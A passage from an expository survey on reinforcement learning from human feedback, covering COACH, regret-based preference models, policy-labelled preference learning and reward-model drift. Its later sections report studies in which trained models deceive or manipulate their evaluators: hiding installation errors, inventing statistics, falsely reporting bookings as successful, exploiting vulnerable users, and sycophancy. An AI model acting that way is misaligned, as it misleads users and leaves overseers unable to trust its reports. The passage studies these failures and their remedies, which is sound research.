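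Two of the authors did all the training. In the block task, most of their early feedback was negative, whereas untrained people usually praise more than they criticise. Their feedback also declined as the agent improved, but they knew how the algorithm worked, so this is weak evidence about what other trainers would do.

### A different algorithm called COACH

Another algorithm with the same abbreviation, COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans, learns from relative corrections instead of praise and criticism. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) warns about the shared name. Both algorithms have versions that use neural networks. The corrective algorithm's version is D-COACH, which Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019) also call Deep COACH in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*.

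In the corrective version, the trainer gives a signal h of +1 or −1 for each part of a continuous action, such as "steer further right" or "brake less". The program turns this into a target action

a_target = a + h·e

where e is a fixed step size, and trains the policy to output the target. The trainer does not evaluate the action's long-run consequences but has to know which direction would improve it.

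This feedback also depends on the current policy, so it can become outdated as the policy improves. Suppose a car should turn its wheels by 20 degrees but turns them by only 10, and each correction adds 5. The first correction produces a target of 15 degrees. Once the car has learned to steer at 20, replaying that target pulls it back towards 15. *From Action Labels to Sets* notes that programs of this kind often have to discard all but recent corrections. Its set-based method avoids this because the right angle is still beyond 10 degrees after the car has improved.

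### Recent tests with people

Arumugam and colleagues left tests with non-expert trainers to future work, and more recent human studies have mostly examined other methods. *Pref-GUIDE*, for example, did not include COACH in its comparisons. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated a fixed set of recordings and often gave different ratings to runs that had earned similar rewards. Simulated raters did not, which is a reason to be cautious about results from simulated trainers, such as those in the cliff world. However, the recordings did not change in response to the ratings, so the study could not test how people react to a learner that improves.

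In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on robots that learn from human feedback. They screened 199 publications from 2020 to 2025 and found 20 that involved real participants and measured effects on both the robot and the person. Half of these were pilot studies with fewer than 25 people, and the participants in the larger studies did not represent the robots' intended users.

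They also ran a virtual reality experiment in which people gave feedback on how a robot moved around them. One group responded when the system asked, and the other responded whenever they chose. The second group's feedback more accurately reflected how safe they felt. COACH also lets the trainer decide when to respond, but the experiment did not test whether a robot would learn better from such feedback.

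## Preferences between behaviours and the policy that produced them

COACH needs a trainer who responds to single actions as the agent takes them. In preference learning, people choose between recordings of an agent's behaviour, and most systems turn these choices into a reward function. To do so, the designer has to make assumptions about what people are comparing and whether that depends on the policy that produced the recordings.

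### From choices to a reward

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the idea to two independent papers from 2011. They note that researchers usually cite a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, as the origin of the modern method. It works in a loop:

1. The current policy acts, and the program cuts its behaviour into short clips.
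2. People compare pairs of clips.
3. A reward model learns to give each step a reward that explains the choices.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to earn that reward, and its new behaviour supplies more clips.

The third step uses the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that *Pref-GUIDE* applied to scores. If S(σ) is the score of clip σ, the probability that a person prefers σ₁ to σ₂ is

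P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = 1/(1 + exp(S(σ₂) − S(σ₁)))

If two behaviours have equal scores, the model gives each a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring behaviour's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 per cent. Training minimises the log loss on people's choices.

The formula does not specify S. Most systems use the summed reward, S(σ) = Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ), which assumes people prefer whichever clip contains more total reward.

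### Summed reward or regret

On the six squares, going up from the start and going left both earn −1. If each clip shows just that one move, the summed-reward model predicts that people will have no preference, although one robot is heading for the dock and the other is taking a detour. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret instead:

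S(σ) = −Σₜ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

V* and Q* are values under the optimal policy. Going up has a regret of 0 and going left has a regret of 2, so the model predicts that 88 per cent of choices will favour going up.

In a deterministic environment, a clip's regret also equals V* at its start, minus its summed reward, minus V* at its end. The model therefore accounts for where a clip begins and ends. In one of the paper's examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward, but most people would probably prefer the second car's driving.

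To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people to drive a delivery van around a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and most moves lost a point or two. The participants then compared three-move clips. Because the participants had learned the rewards, the researchers could calculate the summed reward and regret of each clip.

After filtering, the data contained 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average log loss on held-out preferences was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57, 54 and 50 per cent for the choices people actually made, so regret fits better but still leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one choice. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to favour the clip in which the van's position improved more.

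Both models led to near-optimal driving with about 180 preferences or more, but the regret model did so more often with fewer. The summed-reward model also depended on a second batch of clips that the researchers had collected only to help it. Its policies did worse than random driving without that batch.

### What perfect data could reveal

Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited preferences based on regret would reveal which policies are optimal. A clip's regret is zero if every action in it is optimal and positive otherwise. Suppose people compare every possible pair of clips many times, and the learner finds a reward that fits their choices perfectly. That reward must give the clips the same regret ranking as the true reward. The clips at the top of the ranking contain all the optimal actions and no others, so both rewards have the same optimal policies. The exact reward can remain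 ambiguous, as it does with demonstrations.

The summed-reward model lacks this guarantee in three situations:

- **Choices without errors.** Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a gamble has equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. People who compare summed reward always rank winning above safety and safety above losing. Their ranking is the same whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the gamble is only worth taking if the prize is more than 10. If people sometimes chose the worse clip, the frequency of those errors would reveal the size of the prize.
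- **Tasks that can end early.** Adding a constant to every reward does not affect comparisons between clips of equal length, but it can change a robot that hurries to the dock into one that never docks.
- **Clips of a single step.** The discount factor has no effect on these comparisons, so the data cannot show how much later rewards should count.

The guarantee for regret assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour. The delivery task was designed to make this hard from most squares, and regret still predicted choices better. But the assumption would be stronger for work that raters do not understand well.

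### When the reward is really an advantage

If people compare clips by regret, but a model is fitted on the assumption that they compare summed reward, the model learns a function whose sum over each clip explains their choices. The optimal advantage, A* = Q* − V*, is such a function, and it is not a reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, show why treating it as one often does little harm.

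The optimal advantage, A*, is zero for the best action in any state and negative for every other action. An agent that uses A* as its reward can therefore get a total of at most zero from any state, and it gets zero by always taking the best action. It can identify that action from immediate rewards alone, so the discount factor doesn't change the optimal policy. In simulations, agents trained on the learned advantage also needed less practice than agents trained on the true reward.

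Errors in the estimate can spoil this. In the six-square task, A* is 0 for going up from the start and −2 for coming back down. If the program overestimates every advantage by 1.5, these become 1.5 and −0.5. Each trip up and back then earns 1, so a robot that maximises its total reward circles forever, which is the positive circuits problem again. A robot that takes the action with the highest estimate in each state would still drive into the dock, because adding 1.5 to every action doesn't change which one is highest.

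Knox and colleagues compared these two ways of using the estimate in 1,080 simulated runs. They performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the result depended, as predicted, on whether the best loop's total was positive or negative. Adding steps with zero reward after the end of a task moved the estimates towards the right level but did not remove the problem.

Stored advantages, like the shaped rewards in the locked-door example, can also fail when the environment changes. If a box blocks the way up from the start, pushing at it still scores 0 while the detour scores −2, so the robot keeps pushing.

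The same argument applies to language models fine-tuned with a reward model. Developers usually compare complete answers and train the model as if each answer were a separate task, even in a conversation with many turns. This amounts to setting the discount factor between turns to zero, which is hard to justify if the learned scores are rewards. If the scores are advantages, picking the highest-scoring answer is correct for the whole conversation without assuming a zero discount factor.

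### Teaching people to fit the model

Researchers can try to influence how people judge, rather than fit a model to their judgements. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using the delivery task and a similar game set in space. They showed people each clip's summed reward or regret, taught them to calculate it, or changed only the question. In the question experiment, control groups saw "Which path do you prefer?" Other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage judgements based on summed reward, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage judgements based on regret.

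The table shows how often the intended model predicted people's choices, first in the control group and then in the group that the researchers had tried to influence.

| Method | People per group | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
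| Change the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In every control group, preferences fit the regret model better than the summed-reward model, which supports the earlier finding and left less room to improve the fit with regret. Showing participants the regret or summed-reward values worked for both models, but a real system could not do this without already knowing the reward. The effect of teaching participants to calculate regret did not carry over to the second game. Participants found regret harder to calculate than summed reward, although they agreed more with regret as a standard.

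Choices that fit the model better did not always produce a better reward. People who had learned to compare summed reward did so more consistently, but the rewards learned from their choices often led to poor driving. The clips contained too few examples of one van finishing early while another kept going, so the data could not determine the constant in the reward. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of this kind greatly improved the results.

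The groups were small, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded 33 of 60 people from the question experiment for failing checks of understanding or attention. Some of the significance tests also counted individual choices, although each person made about 50 of them, so the tests may overstate the certainty of the results. Still, developers can easily test a change of wording.

### Three quantities that look alike

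Optimal advantage does not depend on the learner, so people who compared behaviours by it would judge an action the same way however the agent usually behaved. COACH assumes a different kind of advantage, and policy-labelled preference learning uses a third quantity, also called regret.

Suppose the half-trained robot has a new fault. On the top middle square, it turns left three times out of four instead of entering the dock, then comes back and tries again. From that square it earns 3 on average, while a good robot earns 9. From the start, its action values are therefore 2 for going up, 0 for going left and −10 for the stairwell. With its usual mix of actions, V^π is −1.5, while V* is 8.

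| Quantity | Up | Left (the detour) | Right (the stairwell) | Does it depend on the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage over the current policy, Q^π − V^π | +3.5 | +1.5 | −8.5 | Yes, through both terms |
| Optimal advantage, Q* − V* | 0 | −2 | −18 | No |
| Negative regret of the behaviour policy, Q^π − V* | −6 | −8 | −18 | Yes, through what the robot does next |

The behaviour policy is whichever policy produced the clip. If the robot learns to act optimally everywhere, all three rows become 0, −2 and −18.

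For a given robot in a given state, the advantage (Q^π − V^π) and the negative regret (Q^π − V*) differ by the same amount for every action. Either could therefore serve as feedback for COACH, because shifting the feedback for every action by the same amount doesn't change COACH's average update. But only the advantage can reward improvement with a positive score, because negative regret is never above zero.

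The virtual dog experiment does not fit negative regret well, because people scored the step to the left higher after seeing a bad dog. Someone who expects a dog to behave badly later should score the step lower under Q^π − V*, since V* is the same for all dogs. But the experiment asked for ratings of single steps, and people may judge differently when they compare two clips.

### Keeping track of who acted

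Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that comparisons can mislead a learner that has no record of which policy produced each clip. Suppose a rater who knows both robots compares the faulty robot going up with a good robot taking the detour. If the rater judges by Q^π − V*, the scores are −6 and −2, so the formula gives a 98 per cent chance that they prefer the detour. A program that treats this preference as a measure of optimal advantage will rank left above up, although up was the better move and the faulty robot lost points through its later mistakes.

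In an example from Cho and colleagues, data from a poor policy and data from an optimal policy favour different states. Without policy labels, the learner treats all the data as if they came from the optimal policy. It then has to attribute the disagreement to chance in the environment, which distorts its estimates. Cho and colleagues call this likelihood mismatch.

Their method, PPL, builds on contrastive preference learning (CPL), which trains a policy from preferences without a separate reward model. Both methods assume an optimal policy that balances reward with randomness, so that A* = α log π*(a | s), where α sets the weight on randomness. CPL puts the policy it is learning in place of π* and scores a clip by adding up these logarithms. PPL subtracts a penalty for what the behaviour policy π does afterwards:

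Q^π(s, a) − V*(s) = α[log π*(a | s) − D(π, π*; s, a)]

D adds up how far π differs from π* in the states π later visits, with later differences discounted. In the six-square example, D would account for the faulty robot's later mistakes, so the program would no longer have to attribute their effect to the move up.

Calculating D exactly would mean running each old policy again from every step. PPL instead uses the next few steps of the recorded clip and compares the probabilities that the old and new policies give to each action. If PPL uses none of these later steps, it reduces to CPL.

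Cho and colleagues tested PPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, such as opening a drawer and picking an object from a bin. The mixed datasets combined attempts by policies that succeeded 20 and 50 per cent of the time. The table gives their reported success rates, averaged over the six tasks. Cloning copies only the preferred clips, and P-IQL learns a reward model first.

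| Data | Cloning | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar policies, all pairs compared | 58% | 63% | 51% | 68% |
| Similar policies, one comparison per clip | 55% | 69% | 51% | 72% |
| Mixed policies, all pairs compared | 43% | 52% | 34% | 57% |
| Mixed policies, one comparison per clip | 44% | 58% | 40% | 66% |

PPL beat CPL in 22 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset, and had the highest score of all four methods in 14. P-IQL was better than PPL at opening doors in every dataset. CPL was a weak baseline here, since copying the preferred clips worked better on average. Cho and colleagues note that their preference labels may be noisier than those in the original CPL experiments.

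PPL had most of its lead over CPL even when the data came from similar policies, and mixing the policies widened the lead by only about five percentage points. A more direct test replaced the true labels with the assumption that each old policy would always have taken the recorded actions. This lowered performance slightly with similar policies and substantially with mixed ones, so the labels seem to matter most when the data come from agents of different ability.

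However, a program, rather than people, created the preferences from estimated regret, using a trained agent that always succeeded. The experiment therefore shows that the labels help when preferences follow regret, but not that human preferences depend on the behaviour policy in this way.

### Policy labels for language models

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply the same idea to text. The usual method for learning directly from preferences is direct preference optimization (DPO). It scores an answer by how much more likely the model being trained is to write it than a fixed reference model:

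S = α log(π(answer)/π_ref(answer))

The RePO paper argues that this implicitly treats the answers as if the model being trained had written them, which is wrong when older or different models wrote them. RePO adds a term that compares how likely the model being trained and the model that wrote the answer were to produce the rest of each answer.

The experiments used a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on about 16,000 preferences between answers from four other models. On AlpacaEval 2, where another language model judges the answers, RePO's win rate after adjusting for answer length was 36.6 per cent, compared with 23.9 for DPO and 34.7 for KTO, which learns from judgements of single answers as good or bad. KTO did better than RePO on Arena-Hard, a harder set of prompts, with 30.4 per cent against 27.1.

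Knowing which model wrote each answer contributed little to these gains. A version of RePO without that information still scored 35.0 per cent on AlpacaEval 2. This version keeps a term for how likely the learning model is to write the rest of the answer, which may explain most of the improvement over DPO. The two versions performed about equally well on mathematics problems, where the information was less useful because a single model had written all the training answers.

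The version without labels also worked when the learner came from a different family than the model that produced the answers. A Llama model trained this way on answers from a Qwen model solved 62.2 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions, compared with 44.5 per cent with DPO and 61.6 per cent with KTO. These results support the revised training objective more strongly than the claim that a learner needs to know the behaviour policy.

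### A reward model that goes out of date

A reward model can also become less accurate when people's preferences stay the same, because it learns from the old policy's behaviour but has to score the new policy's. The same shift between state distributions causes errors in behavioural cloning. Training the policy makes the problem worse by steering it towards behaviour that the reward model overrates.

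Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly, except that it places one rare kind of bad answer above all the others. If the original policy writes such an answer once in a thousand attempts, only about 0.2 per cent of random pairs contain one bad answer and one good one, so the model ranks 99.8 per cent of pairs correctly. The policy then learns to write bad answers half the time, because they score highest. Half of all pairs now contain one of each, and the model ranks all of them wrongly. Its accuracy on the original policy's answers is still 99.8 per cent, so testing it on the original data would not reveal the problem.

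Christiano and colleagues saw a similar failure in 2017 when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training worked better. Touvron and colleagues also gathered new comparisons each week while training Llama 2, Meta's 2023 chat model, because, they warned, a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if it is not trained on answers from the latest chat model.

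Kaufmann and colleagues likewise list as an advantage of learning from human feedback that the reward can be adjusted as the agent's behaviour changes. But new data do not guarantee good results. Cho and colleagues also ran PPL with comparisons of the learner's latest behaviour, where the policy behind each clip is always known. Starting from scratch, PPL performed about as well as PEBBLE, an established method with a pretraining phase, but its results were sensitive to which clips the program selected for comparison. They did not run a version with the same number of comparisons fixed in advance, so the experiment does not measure the benefit of fresh data.

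A policy label can keep a learner from penalising a good action for an old policy's later mistakes, so an old comparison remains useful after the learner improves. But the label adds no information about behaviour that no old policy produced. Learning about that behaviour requires a fresh comparison, which will help only if the behaviour does not mislead the person judging it.

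## When the learner influences its evaluator

Even fresh feedback can reward the wrong behaviour, because an agent's actions can change what the person judging it sees, believes or wants. The person may see only part of what happened. In an early OpenAI experiment, people thought a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball when it had only moved between the ball and the camera.

An output can also persuade people of something false, even when they see the whole output. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that invented statistics to support a wrong answer. A rater agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as the reason.

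Interacting with the agent can also change a person's preferences. In an example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up happy with her fast food, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

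### When hiding a failure pays

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the rater sees less than the agent does. Let G(τ) be the true return of a run τ. The rater sees only an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(τ | o) about what happened. The run's apparent return, G_obs, is the average of G over that belief. Ordinary RLHF treats the rater's choices as if they were about the run itself, so it trains the policy to maximise

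J_obs(π) = E[G_obs(τ)] instead of J(π) = E[G(τ)]

In the main example, an assistant installs software and the user reads the log. The assistant has already installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can now stop or try to install a second package. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, but a hidden failure subtracts 6 points instead of 5 because the user dislikes concealment.

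Suppose the second installation works only 20 per cent of the time, so it isn't worth trying. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping. If the user thinks the two explanations are equally likely, they will value that log at ½·1 + ½·(1 − 6) = −2 points. Trying and hiding any errors will then look worth an average of 0.2·11 + 0.8·(−2) = 0.6 points to the user.

| What the assistant does next | True value | Value to the user | User's error |
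|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Tries, and logs any errors | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Tries, and hides any errors | −1.8 | 0.6 | +2.4 |

Training selects the worst of the three. Here, hiding errors always looks better than stopping, no matter how suspicious the user is, because it produces either a visible success or the same log as stopping.

More suspicion creates a different problem. If the user thinks there is a 0.9 probability that a silent log means a hidden failure, hiding errors looks worth −1.3 and stopping looks worth −4.4. The assistant then does best by trying openly, which has a true value of −1, to show that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call this problem overjustification and the first one deceptive inflation.

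They prove that at least one of these must occur whenever training prefers a worse policy to the best one, provided each state always produces the same observation. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates a policy's runs, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate them. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

A policy with a lower J can only have a higher J_obs if its E⁺ is higher or its E⁻ is lower.

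The error would disappear if the user knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly. This user would know that the assistant always hides errors, so they would interpret a silent log as a failure worth −5 and correctly value the policy at −1.8. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic, but it shows that feedback can be wrong when it depends too little on the learner's policy, as well as when it depends too much.

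### Answers that became more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes language models better at misleading real people. In one task, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. They trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one learned from judgements of similar arguments and one from general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

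The raters were 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering and ten students who knew the programming language. They had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and earned more when they judged correctly. Training barely changed how often the models were right but greatly changed the raters' judgements.

| Task | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
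|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters put at least as much effort into evaluating the trained model as the original. They used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a rater wrote, while the original model's faulty programs usually failed the first test.

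In the later paper *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on whether ordinary training would have these effects. They found that the program had cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models never saw the passages. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

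They repeated the training with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer language model and written-out reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas it had stayed at around 50 per cent in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy but may not explain the original result on its own.

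*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that many developers shorten texts this way, and that they themselves withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

Chandna and colleagues' critique covers only part of the evidence. They reran one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. A model that is right 72 per cent of the time could still be unusually convincing when it is wrong, which they did not measure. In the programming task, they found that the program had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

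### Training on users' approval

Developers can also train a model on feedback from its users, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, but users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model might learn in this setting. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training, on the approval of users simulated by other language models.

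In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error message the user could not see. Users tended to react badly when told of the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In another, users asked a therapy chatbot about habits such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage them. When only 2 per cent of the therapy users rewarded this, the model learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) did not change.

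Williams and colleagues showed that a model can learn to exploit users who reward harmful answers even when such users are uncommon. They designed the simulated users to reward these answers, so the experiment does not measure how common such users are in practice.

OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with real users when it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and its other changes included better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, but it does not separate their effects.

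OpenAI's automated evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before release liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model. The user test could hardly have exposed the sycophancy, because it relied on the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. It started restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

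In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when user tests look good.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can magnify a slight bias in people's preferences. If answers that endorse the user's belief earn a higher average reward than answers that do not, training makes endorsement more common. Suppose 30 per cent of a model's answers endorse a false belief, and these earn 1 point while the rest earn 0. A common form of training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward) and rescales, which raises the share of endorsing answers to

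0.3e/(0.3e + 0.7) ≈ 54 per cent

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that prevents sycophancy from increasing, which here would be 1 point. To apply it, a developer has to detect which answers endorse the user's belief. The penalty also does not remove the sycophancy the model started with.

Sycophancy remains a problem. In May 2026 the programmer Simon Willison quoted figures from Anthropic, which had found it in 38 per cent of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships. Anthropic described these two subjects as exceptions, and the figures do not show how much of the behaviour came from training on human feedback.

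### Whose preferences should count?

A user who learns the truth about a failed booking will probably regret the thumbs-up. Someone whose preferences have changed may never regret anything. To describe such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process with a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward function becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), and each action can change θ as well as the situation:

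T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Different versions of a person can give the same action different rewards, so the designer has to choose which version's judgement to use. In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially assigns each showing a reward of −100, but the first showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist who assigns each further showing +100.

| Whose judgement counts | What the system does |
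|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him if it plans more than two steps ahead |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him even in a single step |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he already is one |

If Bob's judgement at each moment sets the reward, three showings earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the conversion yields a net gain by the third step. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF for language models to the second row, because people judge an answer after it has affected them.

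Relying on the person's initial judgement can also lead to an outcome they come to hate. Derek wants above all to be a poet, so a system that follows his initial wishes pushes him to become one. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life, but the system does not take his new opinion into account.

Planning fewer steps ahead would protect Bob but not prevent every kind of influence. Clickbait attracts attention immediately but reduces trust later, so a recommender system that plans only a few steps ahead keeps showing it. Carroll and colleagues also propose a stricter rule, under which every possible version of the person must find the system at least as good as having no system. In Bob's case, only doing nothing satisfies this rule. They compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. The examples are invented, so they show how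 objectives conflict, but not how much real systems change people.

### Why advantages do not solve the problem

COACH can tolerate a trainer who misjudges the agent's usual performance, but hiding and persuasion bias the trainer's feedback toward some actions over others, and those errors do not cancel out.

Suppose the software assistant currently chooses each of its three options a third of the time. The true average is −0.6, but the user thinks it is −0.8.

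| Option | True advantage | Advantage as the user sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | +1.6 | −1.2 |
| Try, and log any errors | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Try, and hide any errors | −1.2 | +1.4 |

A conscientious trainer would therefore punish the best option and praise the worst. *Pref-GUIDE* compares scores from the same five seconds, which corrects for slow changes in a trainer's standards but not for anything a clip hides. A policy label doesn't reveal what is hidden either, because it records only which policy acted.

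Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, his feedback may perfectly match the advantage under his new reward function. The feedback alone doesn't show whether he learned something or the system manipulated him.

### Better-informed evaluators

The most direct remedy is to show raters everything that matters. When this takes too much time, a program can try to correct for what they missed. Lang and colleagues built the rater's beliefs into the learning algorithm, so that it treats a rating as a judgment of what the rater thinks happened. In four simulated versions of their installation tasks, the corrected method learned the best policy in three, while ordinary RLHF never did. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings weren't enough to determine the right answer.

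In the remaining version, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so ratings that compare logs cannot reveal how much the user minds the suppression. The method also requires knowing the rater's exact beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes describing beliefs more simply, as the strengths of a few features, such as whether the robot grasped the ball. This work is still theoretical.

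Adding more raters helps only if they make different mistakes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that shared working conditions can bias many raters in the same direction, so checking whether they agree does not reveal the bias. An invented statistic could similarly convince most of the raters.

### Judging after the consequences

A person who has used a product is harder to mislead about it than someone who has only read advice to buy it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore collect feedback after showing the evaluator a simulated outcome. In their shopping task, a chatbot has access to the features of three products and the customer does not. A purchase that lacks a required feature scores −1, buying nothing scores 0, and a suitable purchase scores up to 1, depending on its price.

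A larger language model acted as both customer and judge. When it rated conversations immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the true score fell below zero. One chatbot falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer wanted. When the judge rated conversations only after seeing what the customer had bought and how it turned out, both measures rose, and the trained chatbot admitted that no product met the customer's requirement. People in an online study also made better choices with the chatbots trained on these later ratings and were more satisfied.

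The outcomes may come from the chatbot's own model of the world, as long as the simulation does not depend on what the chatbot told the customer. Under this condition, the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the simulation, though an inaccurate simulation can still mislead the judge.

Liang and colleagues assume that the customer's underlying preferences stay the same. If the conversation changes them, a delayed judgement is closer to the second row of Bob's table, and it rewards the system for turning the customer into someone who approves of the result. Delaying the judgement, which is a remedy for false beliefs, can therefore make the problem of changed preferences worse.

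### Help from other models

Another model can check an answer before a person judges it, or screen the feedback afterwards. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but in the booking task the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety data did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even at up to 75 per cent of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests.

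Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong programs from a model's internal activity. Their detector worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the model trained with RLHF.

Other researchers have used models to break tasks into parts, write tests, criticise answers or debate each other in front of a human judge. Wen and colleagues note that few of these studies measured how well people caught subtle, misleading errors with this help. Training these models on human approval could also recreate the original problem, because a critic rewarded for convincing people may learn to make false objections sound right.
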